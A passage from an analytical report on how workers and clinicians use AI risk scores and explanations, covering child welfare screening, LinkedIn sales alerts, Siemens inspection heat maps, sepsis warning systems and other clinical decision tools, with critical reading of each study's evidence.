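Child welfare is a useful comparison because its staff also work with a risk score and know things about a family that are missing from the model's data. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners answer a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect and recommend whether to investigate. Since 2016, a tool has given them a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child will later enter care. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) explains that the tool condenses hundreds of items of administrative data that workers would struggle to use systematically on their own.

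For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) watched and interviewed nine call screeners and four supervisors. The tool they used showed a score, or a message that an investigation was mandatory, without giving reasons. The county publishes documents about the tool but deliberately tells its screeners little about the model, in case they adjust what they enter to get the score they want.

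The screeners had found their own ways to explain the scores. They guessed the number before running the tool, sometimes as an informal bet with colleagues, and discussed surprising results across the office. Some calculated the score with and without a family member to see how much that person's records changed it. This is an informal version of the "what if" question from the XAI Question Bank. One screener asked for a proper way to remove items from the score and see what happened. The IBM designers had ranked such questions low, but these screeners had used a scoring tool for years and had specific cases they wanted to check.

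They often had good reason to check. In one case, the score seemed high mainly because the tool had counted a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child. In others, parents in a dispute had repeatedly reported each other, and each report could raise the score. A list of influential factors could be more useful here than it was to the fraud analysts, who already had all the relevant data on their screens. A screener who sees that the father's record raised the score can discount it, because she knows he has no contact with the child and the model doesn't take that into account.

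Screeners in Colorado had similar priorities. According to MIT's *Making machine learning more useful to high-stakes decision makers*, they cared more about how each factor, such as the child's age, affected a prediction than about how the model worked. The researchers designed bar graphs to show them each factor's contribution. Neither study randomly assigned screeners to work with or without explanations, so the evidence is about what screeners wanted. The job centre trial suggests that a list of factors can also mislead people.

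Some information screeners need is simpler than a list of factors. In *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, teams consulted a score from 1 to 20 before deciding whether to look into a report. A corner of the screen also showed the predicted chance that the authorities would remove the child from home within two years. The chance was 14% for a score of 15, and 48% even for the maximum of 20. The teams appear to have discussed only the score, and someone who hears "15 out of 20" could easily imagine a much higher risk than 14%.

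## Sales staff at LinkedIn and inspectors at a Siemens factory

Lists of influential factors barely helped the fraud analysts and misled some of the job counsellors. Two company trials reported better results with explanations in other formats. LinkedIn rewrites the factors as sentences for its sales staff, and inspectors at a Siemens factory used heat maps that marked where a circuit board might be faulty.

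### From "job_view_s4" to a sentence

LinkedIn sells companies job slots, which they use to advertise vacancies. Its data scientists built a model that takes more than 100 inputs and predicts which customers will buy extra slots when they renew their contracts. For one customer, LIME explained the prediction with a list that included "job_view_s4: 0.013", which a salesperson would not understand. *CrystalCandle* (Yang, Negoescu and Ahammad, 2021) describes software that turns the same information into "Views per job changed from 200 to 300 (+50%) in the last month."

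The conversion takes four steps:

1. A data scientist groups related inputs and gives each group a plain name. "Job_view_s3" and "job_view_s4" record the views per job two months ago and last month, so both go under "views per job".
2. The data scientist picks a sentence template for each group, with gaps for the numbers. The software fills the gaps with the customer's own figures.
3. LIME, SHAP or a similar method scores every input. Each sentence takes the highest score in its group, so if the two inputs score 0.2 and 0.6, the sentence gets 0.6.
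4. The software ranks the sentences by score and removes near-repeats. A sentence about viewers per job, with a score of 0.3, would drop out because it largely repeats the one about views.

Data scientists can also adjust what staff see. They can hide a sentence unless the number rose by more than 10%, or push an input down the ranking if it predicts sales well but staff would learn little from it. These settings make the alerts easier to read but less faithful to the model. If a prediction depends mostly on an input that the data scientists have pushed down, the salesperson may never see that input.

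The first alerts still confused people. One of them read "Distinct countries of job posts changed value", and sales staff couldn't tell whether this meant the countries where people viewed the posts or the countries where the customer was looking for workers. The second meaning seems to have been the right one, since an alert pictured in the paper refers to countries where the posts seek talent. LinkedIn's data scientists held several working sessions with sales staff to ask whether each description meant anything to them, and rewrote the unclear ones. A computed test of the explanation's accuracy would not have caught this problem, because the numbers were correct.

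Writing the templates by hand takes time, although LinkedIn reused over 80% of them for a second product. By the end of 2020, the software was producing six kinds of sales recommendation for more than 5,000 sales representatives, who looked after over three million customer accounts.

### What the alerts did for sales

LinkedIn's earlier alerts followed simple rules, such as flagging a customer whose views per job had risen by more than 10%. In the division that sells training, staff clicked on 5.9% of the new alerts and 2.4% of the rule-based ones. In the recruitment division, the rates were 2.3% and 1.7%. Yang and colleagues waited a month after the launch before counting clicks, so that novelty would affect the results less.

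The new alerts had explanations and also came from a better model, so the click rates can't separate their effects. For the job-slot alerts, staff also had to click to reach the page with the reasons. If those were the clicks LinkedIn counted, staff clicked before reading any explanation.

LinkedIn then tested the new alerts by splitting each salesperson's customers at random and showing alerts for only one group. Over three months, 17.0% of job-slot sales opportunities succeeded with alerts and 14.0% without (p = 0.084). The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly −1 to +7 percentage points, so the alerts may have had no effect. For a second product, a tool for recruiters, the rates were 9.6% with alerts and 5.9% without (p = 0.214), but that test coincided with pandemic hiring freezes.

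Yang and colleagues also report that average spending per customer doubled with job-slot alerts, from $32,626 to $65,733 (p = 0.074). These figures are inconsistent, because the difference is about five times its standard error, which would normally give a p-value far below 0.001. Either the table contains a mistake or the researchers used a test they don't describe.

Even a clear result would not have isolated the effect of the explanation, because salespeople received no alerts for customers in the control group, and so had neither a prediction nor a prompt to call them. An alert that only named a promising customer might have worked just as well. The fraud experiments avoided this problem by including a condition with the score alone.

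The test could also overstate the alerts' total benefit. The same salespeople handled both groups of customers, and they may have spent more time on customers with alerts and less on the others. Some of the extra sales in one group could then have been offset by lost sales in the other.

The sentences themselves may have been useful. The fraud analysts already had all the relevant data on their screens, whereas LinkedIn's salespeople had to collect figures such as views per job from several reports. Some salespeople said that having everything in one place saved them time, but a customer summary unrelated to the model could have done the same. The only formal survey of staff had ten replies, with an average rating of 3.5 out of 5.

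*Unlocking Sales Growth* (Jena, Yang and Tan, 2023) reports a later, larger trial in which staff saw a score for how much each customer's spending was likely to grow or shrink. They could hover over an icon to see CrystalCandle's reasons. After six months, renewal sales relative to target were 8.08% higher for customers with scores than for those without, with about 4,500 customers in each group. The paper gives no margin of error for this figure. It also reports that staff who became regular users of the scores did better than similar colleagues who used them only occasionally, but more motivated salespeople may have been more likely to keep using the tool.

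This control group had no scores either. Jena and colleagues explain that giving scores to only some of the staff could have affected people's pay, and that a placebo would have required showing staff distorted scores. They could have avoided both problems by showing every customer's score and switching off the icon for a random half.

### Heat maps on circuit boards

In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) made the comparison that LinkedIn left out. In the summer of 2021, they asked workers at a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland, to inspect 200 photographs of circuit boards in 35 minutes. Twenty-eight of the boards had a defect, such as a missing or wrong component.

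Every worker saw a photograph of the board being inspected, a reference picture of a faultless board, and a quality score from 0 to 100. A score below 90 meant that a defect was likely. A random half also saw a heat map. The AI had learned only from pictures of faultless boards, and the heat map coloured the areas where the inspected board differed most from them, so a missing component would usually appear as a bright patch.

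The final sample had 48 workers with almost 14 years' experience on average. Of these, 22 saw the score alone and 26 also saw heat maps. Senoner and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faultless boards approved and the share of defective boards rejected. It was 88.6% with the score alone and 96.3% with heat maps, a gain of 7.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 12.0). Workers with the score alone caught 82% of defects, and those with heat maps caught 93%. Both groups took about five seconds per board.

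The researchers left out eight other workers, six of whom had run out of time. Five of those six saw only the score, so the heat maps may have helped slower workers to finish, although with such small numbers this could be chance. The exclusions don't explain the gain in accuracy, which was 8.1 points with everyone included.

In 2024, the same team ran a parallel experiment online with 113 radiologists in the United States. The radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which had at least one. Heat maps raised their balanced accuracy from 79.1% to 83.8%, a gain of 4.7 points (1.1 to 8.3). The table shows the averages from both experiments as mistakes per person.

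| Mistakes per person | Score alone | Score and heat map | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit boards: defects missed, out of 28 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Circuit boards: faultless boards rejected, out of 172 | 8 | Fewer than 1 | 3 |
| X-rays: images with lesions missed, out of 7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 2 |
| X-rays: false alarms, out of 43 | 14 | 10 | 3 |

With the score alone, factory workers made about 13 mistakes each, but would have made only five by copying the AI. With heat maps, they made about three. In both groups, the radiologists missed fewer lesions than the AI but raised many more false alarms. Heat maps reduced only the false alarms. Senoner and colleagues think the radiologists were cautious because missing a lesion is worse than ordering an unnecessary scan.

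### Following the AI and overruling it

The factory workers came closer to appropriate reliance. Those with heat maps followed 98.6% of the AI's correct predictions, compared with 93.5% for those with the score alone. They overruled 96.9% of its wrong predictions, compared with 86.4%.

Senoner and colleagues report that the AI was wrong about only five of the 200 boards, so the second result depends on very few images. By that count, workers with heat maps overruled 126 of the 130 wrong predictions they saw, and workers with the score alone overruled 95 of 110, a difference of about half a board per worker. The heat maps made a far bigger difference when the AI was right. Workers with the score alone overruled about 13 correct predictions each, and those with heat maps overruled about three.

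Heat maps made the radiologists agree with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. With heat maps, they followed 82.1% of its correct predictions, compared with 72.4% without, and overruled 50.8% of its wrong ones, compared with 57.7%. However, the AI was wrong about only five images, and the paper gives no significance test for the drop in overruling. Since the AI was right about the other 45, anything that made radiologists agree with it more often would probably have improved their accuracy, even if they couldn't tell its correct predictions from its wrong ones.

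### Why a marked spot helped the inspectors

An inspector can check the heat map by looking at the board. If the map marks a corner, she compares that corner with the reference picture to see whether a component is missing. This is much quicker than searching a whole board in ten seconds, and she doesn't have to trust the AI's answer. A fraud analyst can't do the same with a SHAP chart, because confirming that an order came from a new device doesn't establish whether the order is fraudulent.

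Senoner and colleagues say that the heat map adds no information to the AI's predictions, which are the same with or without it. But it shows the worker where the suspected fault is, which the score does not. The AI passed two of the defective boards, so the 26 workers with heat maps had 52 chances between them to catch these. They accepted only four wrong predictions of any kind, so they must have caught at least 48. The heat maps may explain this, because a small fault may barely lower the score for the whole board but still show up as a bright patch.

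Workers with heat maps still missed about two defects each, nearly all on boards that the AI had correctly flagged. The workers may have looked at the marked area and thought it was fine, or ignored it because they were in a hurry.

Senoner and colleagues repeated the factory task with people recruited online, and the results support the idea that the heat maps helped by making the boards easier to check. They chose the circuit boards for this test because even a layperson can compare a board with a reference picture. Among 288 participants, those with heat maps caught 78% of the defects, compared with 66% for those with the score alone, and their balanced accuracy was 6.3 points higher. These gains were close to those of the factory workers, so the benefit doesn't seem to depend on years of experience.

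X-rays are harder to check in this way. Healthy chests vary a lot, so the radiologists had no reference picture, and a radiologist can't always tell from the marked area whether a faint shadow is a lesion. Their heat maps also came from a different method, which marks the areas that most influenced the AI's prediction, not the areas that differ from a healthy chest. A radiologist may therefore see where the AI found its evidence and still not know whether the evidence is good.

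The experiments did not directly test this account of the difference. The researchers could have tested it by removing the reference picture for some factory workers, or by giving some of them placebo heat maps that marked random spots. If random spots had also improved accuracy, the real heat maps might have helped by making workers look more carefully.

### How close the exercise came to the production line

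The exercise resembled the inspectors' job in many ways. The workers knew the products, the photographs were real, and the screen followed the design of the factory's inspection system, including the reference picture. Senoner and colleagues describe the task as an exact copy of a real one.

Still, the workers judged a fixed set of photographs, and their decisions didn't affect which boards went to customers. The researchers had built the AI for the study, so the workers had never used it before, and they used it for only one session. Over several months, they might have learned which bright patches were harmless, or come to trust the heat maps so much that they stopped looking at the rest of the board. On a live production line, dust or a change in lighting could also cause the AI to make mistakes. The heat map might then mark the dust, which an inspector would recognise, but frequent false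 alarms could lead her to ignore the heat map.

Defects were also more common than usual, at 14% of the boards. The researchers argue that this probably had little effect on their findings because both groups saw the same photographs. That makes the comparison fair, but the benefit could still be larger or smaller on the production line. If 100 boards in 10,000 were defective and error rates matched those in the experiment, workers with the score alone would catch 82 defects and reject about 475 faultless boards. Workers with heat maps would catch 93 and reject about 40, so most of the benefit would come from rejecting fewer faultless boards.

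But workers might behave differently when defects are rare. The gap between the experiment and real work is much wider for the radiologists, because one in seven of the experiment's images showed a lesion, while lung nodules, a common type of lesion, appear in only about 1 in 500 chest X-rays.

### Live tests that isolate the explanation

LinkedIn tested its alerts over months of ordinary work with real customers, but its comparison could not separate the effect of the explanations from that of the predictions. The Siemens experiment could, but it was a 35-minute exercise. The job centre trial isolated the effect of the explanations in live use, but it randomised only six centres.

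A company that wants to do both needs a lot of data. Suppose LinkedIn gave all its staff the same predictions but gave only one group the reasons, and the reasons raised the success rate from 17% to 18%. To detect that difference by the usual statistical standards, the trial would need about 23,000 sales opportunities in each group. Judging by its standard errors, the job-slot test had about 1,600 in total.

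Companies that serve the public can reach these numbers more easily. *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services*, a 2025 case study of news recommendation, describes a live test from 2017 at Blendle, a Dutch news site. In a survey before the test, readers said they would like explanations for recommended articles. But readers who were shown explanations did not open significantly more articles than those who were not. The researchers suspected that the explanations were not prominent enough.

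Netflix ran a much larger test on its mobile app, with tens of millions of members over five weeks. In *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations*, Kong, Tan and colleagues (2026) describe how a language model wrote short sentences linking a recommended title to one the member had already watched, for example because both were heartfelt holiday romances. Another model checked each sentence, and Netflix dropped any that still failed after three rewrites. Compared with members who saw no explanations, those who saw them shifted their viewing towards titles they had not watched before and had more browsing sessions that ended with them playing something.

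The live test isolated the effect of adding the sentences. But the language model wrote them from information about the two titles, not from the recommendation system's calculations, and many members could receive the same sentence. Kong and colleagues therefore measured the effect of giving people a plausible reason, which may not have been the system's actual reason. Without a placebo, such as a plain description of the film, the test can't show whether the link to an earlier title mattered. A viewer who follows a poor recommendation loses an evening at most, so the result is a weak guide to how inspectors or sales staff would use explanations at work.

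## Hospital clinicians: what they ask of an AI warning

Sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection that can make organs fail, is the leading cause of death in US hospitals. Some hospitals have used AI to warn of it long enough for staff to describe what working with the alerts is like. These staff asked for surprisingly little explanation, and their views are more informative than those of clinicians who have only seen a prototype.

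### Sepsis Watch and the nurse's phone call

Sendak, Futoma and colleagues (2019), in *The Human Body is a Black Box*, describe Sepsis Watch, a system at Duke University's hospital that was among the first large neural networks in routine clinical care. It works like this:

1. When a patient comes into the emergency department, the software runs her electronic health record through the model.
2. If the model rates her as high risk, a card with her details appears on an iPad, which a nurse checks regularly.
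3. The nurse phones the emergency doctor in charge of the patient and passes on the risk category.
4. If the doctor agrees that the patient needs treatment for sepsis, the nurse tracks her on the iPad until the recommended treatment is complete.

The designers reduced the model's continuous score to three brightly coloured categories (low, medium and high) so that staff would have less to take in. *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, an interview study with the nurses and emergency doctors, adds that the nurses also gave the doctors their own assessment. The doctors therefore got their explanation from a colleague who had looked at the case and could answer questions.

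Sendak and colleagues had several reasons for not prioritising explaining the model's reasoning. Doctors have no agreed definition of sepsis, and experts who review the same cases often disagree about who has it. Nobody fully understands how it develops, so it isn't clear what a correct explanation of a prediction would look like. Doctors also rely on laboratory tests without knowing exactly how they work. They know how often a test misses a disease or raises a false alarm, and they trust regulators to check the laboratories.

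The comparison with laboratory tests is imperfect because a blood test measures much the same thing in every hospital, while a model trained on one hospital's records can do badly in another with different patients or record-keeping. The Duke team dealt with this by testing the model on the hospital's own patients and documenting it thoroughly. Front-line doctors had also proposed the project, and clinicians worked on it throughout.

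The evidence comes from 27 interviews and more than 30 hours of observation by an independently funded anthropologist, and from the experience of the people who built the system. The case shows that a hospital can adopt a warning system that doesn't explain each alert. But nobody compared Sepsis Watch with a version that gave reasons, so reasons might still have helped.

### What TREWS users relied on

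Clinicians who used TREWS, a sepsis warning system from Johns Hopkins University, could look up which factors had contributed to a patient's risk, but they had little time to do so. Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022), in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, interviewed 20 doctors and nurses at a 285-bed hospital where TREWS had been running for at least six months.

None of the 20 clinicians fully understood the model. Some thought it checked whether measurements had crossed fixed thresholds, as the hospital's previous alert had done, but it had learned combinations of risk factors from past patients. Some were curious about the model but did not think seeing the logic behind a particular alert would change their decision.

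The clinicians trusted the system because they had watched how it behaved with different kinds of patient, and because colleagues or heads of department had recommended it. Many had also read about how the developers built and tested it. One emergency doctor wanted to know whether the patients in the tests resembled those in his or her own department. Being able to question the developers and adjust how sensitive the alerts were also helped staff trust the system.

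The developers' most important design decision may have been to hold each alert back until there was some sign that an organ was failing. Doctors wanted to confirm alerts by examining the patient, and the delay let them do this, but it gave up part of the advantage of early prediction.

Clinicians accepted TREWS even though most of its alerts were false alarms. It issued 31,591 alerts over two years at five hospitals. Staff evaluated 89% of them and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those they evaluated. Elsewhere, fewer than 20% of patients flagged by rules like those behind the previous alert had sepsis. The previous alert also kept firing for the same patient after a doctor had ruled out sepsis, and one doctor called it "irritating".

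A less successful system shows why clinicians ask about validation. According to the commentary *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, the widely used Epic Sepsis Model reportedly identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases. The figure dropped to 63% when researchers used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% with data from before anyone ordered a blood culture. The model had partly learned to detect that doctors were already worried, as in the earlier example of an urgent heart scan raising the heart-failure score. An alert reader might have noticed this from a chart of influential factors, but comparing the accuracy before and after doctors became suspicious shows it directly.

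Staff at one large hospital system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic alerts in 2023. The commentary attributes much of TREWS's better record to nurses' and doctors' involvement in its design, but notes that the two systems also differed in training data, definition of sepsis and support from hospitals.

The TREWS interviews come from a single hospital where the system was popular, and the research team's affiliations included Bayesian Health, a company that sells clinical AI. Clinicians who said that reasons wouldn't change their decisions were predicting their own behaviour, and they could be wrong, just as the fraud analysts were wrong to think that explanations were helping them.

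### Treatment advice as something to negotiate

A sepsis alert prompts a doctor to look at a patient, but treatment advice also requires the doctor to decide how much of it to follow. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) studied how 24 intensive care clinicians in Pittsburgh made this decision, by having them talk through real past cases of sepsis.

The advice came from an existing model called the AI Clinician. It sorts patients into 750 states based on their vital signs and test results, and for each state it selects the treatment that past records suggest would give the best chance of survival. The 25 possible treatments combine five levels of intravenous fluid with five levels of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. No hospital had yet tested the model's advice on current patients, so nobody knew for certain which recommendations were right.

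Sivaraman and colleagues found that clinicians dealt with the advice in four ways. The last column of the table gives a made-up example in which the model recommends more fluid and a low dose of vasopressor.

| Pattern | How the clinician treats the advice | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | It affects none of their decisions | Treats the patient as if the screen were blank |
| Consider | They accept or override each recommendation as a whole | Gives both the fluid and the drug, or sets the advice aside |
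| Negotiate | They weigh the parts separately, and may follow, adjust or delay each one | Starts the drug but waits an hour before giving more fluid |
| Rely | They accept at least part of the advice every time | Gives the drug here, and follows some part of the advice in every other case |

Explanations made the clinicians rate the AI as more useful and feel more confident in their own decisions, but did not noticeably change how often they agreed with its recommendations. The fraud experiment had a similar result. The Pittsburgh study had no correct answer to compare the decisions with, so it is harder to tell whether the extra confidence there was a problem.

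Negotiation is also difficult to measure. A researcher who counts only full agreement would record the clinician who gives the drug but delays the fluid as rejecting the advice, even though it changed what she did. Another concern is medical, because the model recommended the fluid and the drug as a combination, and a doctor who follows only half of the advice gives a treatment the model did not recommend. She may have good reasons, since she can see things about the patient that the data leave out, but the model's estimate of survival no longer applies.

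*Prescribing a dose of transparency* (Haas, Högemann and Thomas, 2026) reports that the Pittsburgh clinicians found comparisons between alternative treatments especially persuasive. This fits the finding that people usually want to know why the answer is P rather than Q. A doctor who was about to give more fluid learns little from a list of the patient's abnormal results, because she has already seen them. A comparison of the expected outcomes with and without the fluid addresses her decision.

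### Accuracy first, with conditions

Most other interview studies ask clinicians about tools they have never used. For *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications* (2025), Hughes-Noehrer, Channer and colleagues interviewed 23 UK clinicians about software that reads electrocardiograms (ECGs), which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Most did not much mind whether they could understand how an algorithm reached its answer, as long as the algorithm was highly accurate. One emergency doctor said, "In clinical practice, I actually want to know less," explaining that staff were already overwhelmed.

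The clinicians' apparent rejection of explanations depends on how the researchers defined them. They described explainability as the ability to follow every step an algorithm takes to produce its output, which few busy doctors would want. The same clinicians liked a display that coloured the relevant parts of the trace, because it showed them where to look. One said that seeing the right section highlighted added weight to the conclusion. That display is a local explanation by the usual definition, so the interviews are better evidence against long technical explanations than against explanations in general.

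The condition about accuracy matters too, because ECG machines already print automatic diagnoses, which most of the interviewees distrusted and several had been taught to ignore. A junior doctor recalled being terrified when a machine reported a serious heart attack that the doctor could not find on the trace. Highlighting the part of the trace that led to the diagnosis might have settled that case quickly.

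A questionnaire in Spain found a similar order of priorities. For *Towards HCXAI*, Cadena-Yanez, Bernardini and Gómez interviewed six healthcare professionals and surveyed 41. Respondents ranked clinical validation and the risk of bias above explainability as factors in whether to trust an AI system, but consistently asked for explanations too. They also trusted AI more with administrative work than with decisions about patients.

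Mingels and Penders (2026), in *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, reanalysed interviews from 2024 with eight Dutch clinicians and eight AI experts. The experts focused on technical characteristics and performance measures. The clinicians wanted more than accuracy figures; they wanted to know how to use an output and what to do about it within their existing routines. They largely relied on their institutions to make sure that a system was trustworthy, but said they had little legal or organisational support when it was uncertain or wrong.

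The two sets of priorities can be reconciled. A doctor can care a great deal about whether a system works and still expect the hospital to have checked the figures. She then needs to know what to do about the patient in front of her. This arrangement fails if the hospital hasn't checked them, and the Epic figures suggest that a single headline number isn't enough.

*Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) describes a panel that included 11 health professionals, along with patients, software developers and students. When asked what would make clinical AI transparent, panel members most often mentioned where its information came from, whether AI had been involved, what data it used and whether a person had reviewed the result. None of these four requests was for the reasoning behind a particular output. What they asked for did not change meaningfully after they learned what explanation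 methods can and can't do. Nearly half had never come across the idea of AI transparency before, so their first answers were not settled expert views.

### When two explanation methods disagree

Two explanation methods can give different reasons for the same prediction, as LIME and TreeInterpreter did for the retailer's orders. Such a disagreement could matter more in a hospital, because the reason given for an alert may determine what a nurse checks first.

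Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, asked seven doctors and seven nurses working in Australian intensive care what they would make of such a disagreement. The researchers showed them a prototype that predicts up to eight hours ahead whether a patient will get worse. For each of two patients, the screen listed the three main factors behind the prediction according to two different methods.

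For the first patient, Method 1 put the vital sign that had triggered the hospital's alarm at the top of its list, and Method 2 left it out. For the second patient, both methods included the right vital sign but ranked it differently.

The disagreement did not worry the clinicians much as long as the prediction was right. Twelve of the 14 said an explanation should prompt them to review the patient and be only one of many things they considered. Three pointed out that different reasons can lead to the same decision. If breathing rate is on one list and blood pressure is on the other, the nurse will probably go to the bedside and measure both.

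One senior doctor said that the disagreement wasn't an issue, because clinicians often reach the same conclusion from different evidence. The same doctor also worried that a piece of information out of context could make him or her less certain. Both reactions are reasonable, because a second plausible reason does little harm if the doctor is going to examine the patient anyway, but a strange one can cast doubt on a correct alert.

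The test was easy because both predictions were correct and the interviews took place away from the ward. A harder case is a false alarm that one method explains with a sensible-looking reason and the other with an odd one. A clinician who sees only the sensible reason might treat a patient unnecessarily. Rahman and colleagues say future research should examine predictions that conflict with what clinicians expect.

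Clinicians also tended to judge the explanations by whether they matched their own thinking. Twelve said that such a match would build trust, and one senior doctor preferred Method 2 in one of the examples because it fitted "my ground truth". An experienced doctor's view of a patient is useful evidence, but agreement with it doesn't show which method describes the model more accurately. A hospital that chose the most popular method could end up with the one that best matches what staff already believe.

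### Which format clinicians prefer

Preference surveys usually favour SHAP. Haas and colleagues interviewed 15 German heart specialists and other cardiovascular staff, who compared three explanations of the same predicted risk that a patient's heart failure was about to get worse. Most preferred the SHAP chart because it was easy to read. They found Anchors too superficial. It gives a short rule under which the prediction would stay the same.

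Clinicians liked counterfactual explanations because these suggest what to do. But correcting a blood value could improve the score without helping the patient, just as cancelling the urgent heart scan would. Haas and colleagues conclude that counterfactuals need careful limits before anyone uses them to plan treatment.

Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025), in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, had 10 Italian clinicians rate explanations of whether COVID-19 patients needed to be in hospital. The clinicians again rated SHAP highest overall, but individual preferences varied widely. An emergency medicine clinician and an infectious diseases clinician independently rated each case, and no pair reached even moderate agreement about any of the three methods.

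The study also gives a reason not to choose explanations by how highly clinicians rate them. Each clinician saw five predictions that matched what had happened to the patient and five that did not. On average, they agreed with 86% of the predictions, so even if they accepted every matching one, they must have accepted at least 36 of the 50 mismatched predictions shown across the group. Accepting some of those may have been defensible, because the benchmark was whether doctors had admitted the patient during the pandemic, and that decision could have been wrong. Still, the clinicians knew that some predictions were mistaken, and the explanations they rated highly did not make them very suspicious.

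SHAP's lead may also reflect the alternatives it was compared with. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (2026) summarises a controlled study in which 63 surgeons and physicians made decisions about blood products before operations. They rated explanations in a clinician-friendly format higher than raw SHAP charts for acceptance, trust and usability. LinkedIn's sales staff had also needed explanations put into a form that suited them.

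### Checking a prediction against the video

A Norwegian project assumed at first that clinicians would want to know how its model worked, but ended up giving them something much simpler. The model estimates an infant's risk of cerebral palsy, a lifelong movement disorder, from a three-minute video. Its developers trained it on 557 videos collected over 17 years. Specialists usually can't diagnose cerebral palsy confidently until a child is one or two, and they rely heavily on an intuitive sense of how an infant moves.

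Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues followed the project for 18 months (*What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?*, 2026). The developers first asked clinicians what explanations they would need, but the clinicians found this hard to answer in the abstract, even with mock-ups. So the developers showed three clinicians predictions for real infants, without explanations, to see what they would ask. To protect the children, the hospital allowed this only after the clinicians had decided on further care.

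The first infant scored 1%, which matched the clinicians' view, and they shrugged. The second also scored 1%, but this time the clinicians were slightly worried. One specialist asked to see what the model had detected in the video, to find out whether she and the model were "thinking alike".

The developers then watched the clinicians settle a disagreement about another infant. The clinician who had noticed possible signs replayed a ten-second clip several times and pointed at the screen until the other two saw them too. Nobody put the signs into words. This gave the developers the idea for a graph of the model's risk estimate for each five-second stretch of video, so that clinicians could replay the stretches with high scores.

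The clinicians had the graph ready for the third infant. The overall risk was 8%, with a rise in the last 30 seconds. They replayed that part, saw a clenched fist and the position of a foot, and decided that without other signs these were probably a coincidence.

The model and the clinicians seriously disagreed only about the eighth infant. The model gave a risk of 76%, while the clinicians thought it was low. The specialist wondered what she had missed, watched the video again and did a further assessment of the infant's movements, which did not go very well. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy, but they decided to monitor the child more closely.

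One developer concluded that explainable AI had not convinced the clinicians and that "it is just the output". By this report's definitions, though, the graph is a local explanation, because it shows which parts of the input the model scored as risky. Like the heat maps at the Siemens factory, it lets an expert go straight to the marked place and look.

The graph shows when the model's score rose but not why. The clinicians themselves identified the clenched fist as the reason, but the model may have been responding to something else in those seconds, such as a change in lighting. The inspectors at Siemens could at least compare the marked spot with a picture of a faultless board.

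The project also provides only weak evidence that the clinicians' trust was justified. Nine in ten infants in the screening programme do not have cerebral palsy, so a useless model that scored every child at 1% would have broadly agreed with the clinicians about eight of the nine infants. Sporsem and colleagues studied how the developers learned what clinicians needed, and did not report which children turned out to have the condition. The eighth infant's case is more encouraging, because the graph led the specialist to look again instead of accepting or dismissing the score. But the score could have been a false alarm, which would mean extra check-ups and more worry for the parents.

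### Reasons, validation and time

In the review *Improving Explainability and Integrability of Medical AI*, 14 of 16 articles stressed that health professionals need an explanation alongside the output. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the articles were chosen for being about explainability, and people who are asked about explanations tend to say they want them. In interviews about everyday use, such as those with TREWS staff, people also bring up training, colleagues and interruptions.

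A doctor can learn from validation that 38% of alerts turn out to be sepsis, which helps her decide whether the system deserves her attention. To judge whether a particular alert is one of the 38%, she also needs evidence about the patient, which she can get from an explanation, a nurse or her own examination. TREWS users could do without the explanation largely because they had the patient in front of them. The cerebral palsy specialists had already examined the infant but still wanted to see the evidence, because the signs are easy to miss.

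How much clinicians want to read depends on their task and on how long they have.

| Situation | Time pressure | What clinicians used or asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency doctor taking a call about sepsis | Very high | A risk category, and a nurse who knows the case |
| Ward or intensive care staff watching many patients | High | Whom to see next, and trends in vital signs |
| Intensive care doctor choosing a treatment | Moderate | How the advice compares with the alternatives |
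| Specialist reviewing an infant's video | Low | The passages that raised the score, to replay |
| Clinicians deciding whether to trust a new system | Low | Tests on similar patients, and colleagues' experience |

Clinicians' requests can conflict even within one setting. Of the 14 Australian clinicians, seven wanted explanations that were simple, short and optional, while nine wanted more about the patient's history and circumstances, so at least two asked for both. One compromise is to show a one-line reason and let clinicians click for the details. An HIV clinician in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support* described using explanations this way, opening one only if the AI's risk rating differed from the clinician's own.

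Explanations on demand save time and can help to settle disagreements, but they won't catch mistakes that the doctor and the model share. If both wrongly rate a patient as low risk, the doctor has no reason to open the explanation, even if it would have shown that the model had ignored an important test result.

Rahman and colleagues conclude that junior staff need explanations more than senior staff, and that the need fades as people get used to a system. Both claims are plausible, and the second fits what experienced TREWS users said. The evidence for the first is thin because only two of the 14 participants linked the need for explanations to experience, and only three of the 14 were junior. *Bridging the Trust Gap* (2026) found that 14 clinicians in Bangladesh with less than five years' experience preferred a combination of explanations to any single method, but it had no senior group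 to compare them with. Junior doctors may want more explanation and be less able to tell when it is wrong.

Legal responsibility also gives senior doctors a reason to want evidence. The cerebral palsy specialist said she would have to answer for the final decision, whatever the model predicted. Mansi and Riedl (2025) interviewed 10 physicians about the errors they expected from medical AI, and argue in *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* that designers have paid too little attention to doctors' legal concerns. A doctor who might have to defend a decision months later could want a record of the reasons for an alert, even if she had no time to read them at the time of the alert.

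Patients may not want the same explanations as clinicians. *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a news article, reports on a study that gave clinical scenarios to physicians and to people standing in for patients. Both groups valued explanations of causes and mechanisms, but the stand-ins were significantly more satisfied with counterfactual explanations. Patients have an obvious reason to care how the outcome could be different, but the stand-ins were only imagining an illness, and people who have just received a diagnosis may react differently.

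## Hospital clinicians: whether explanations expose a model's mistakes

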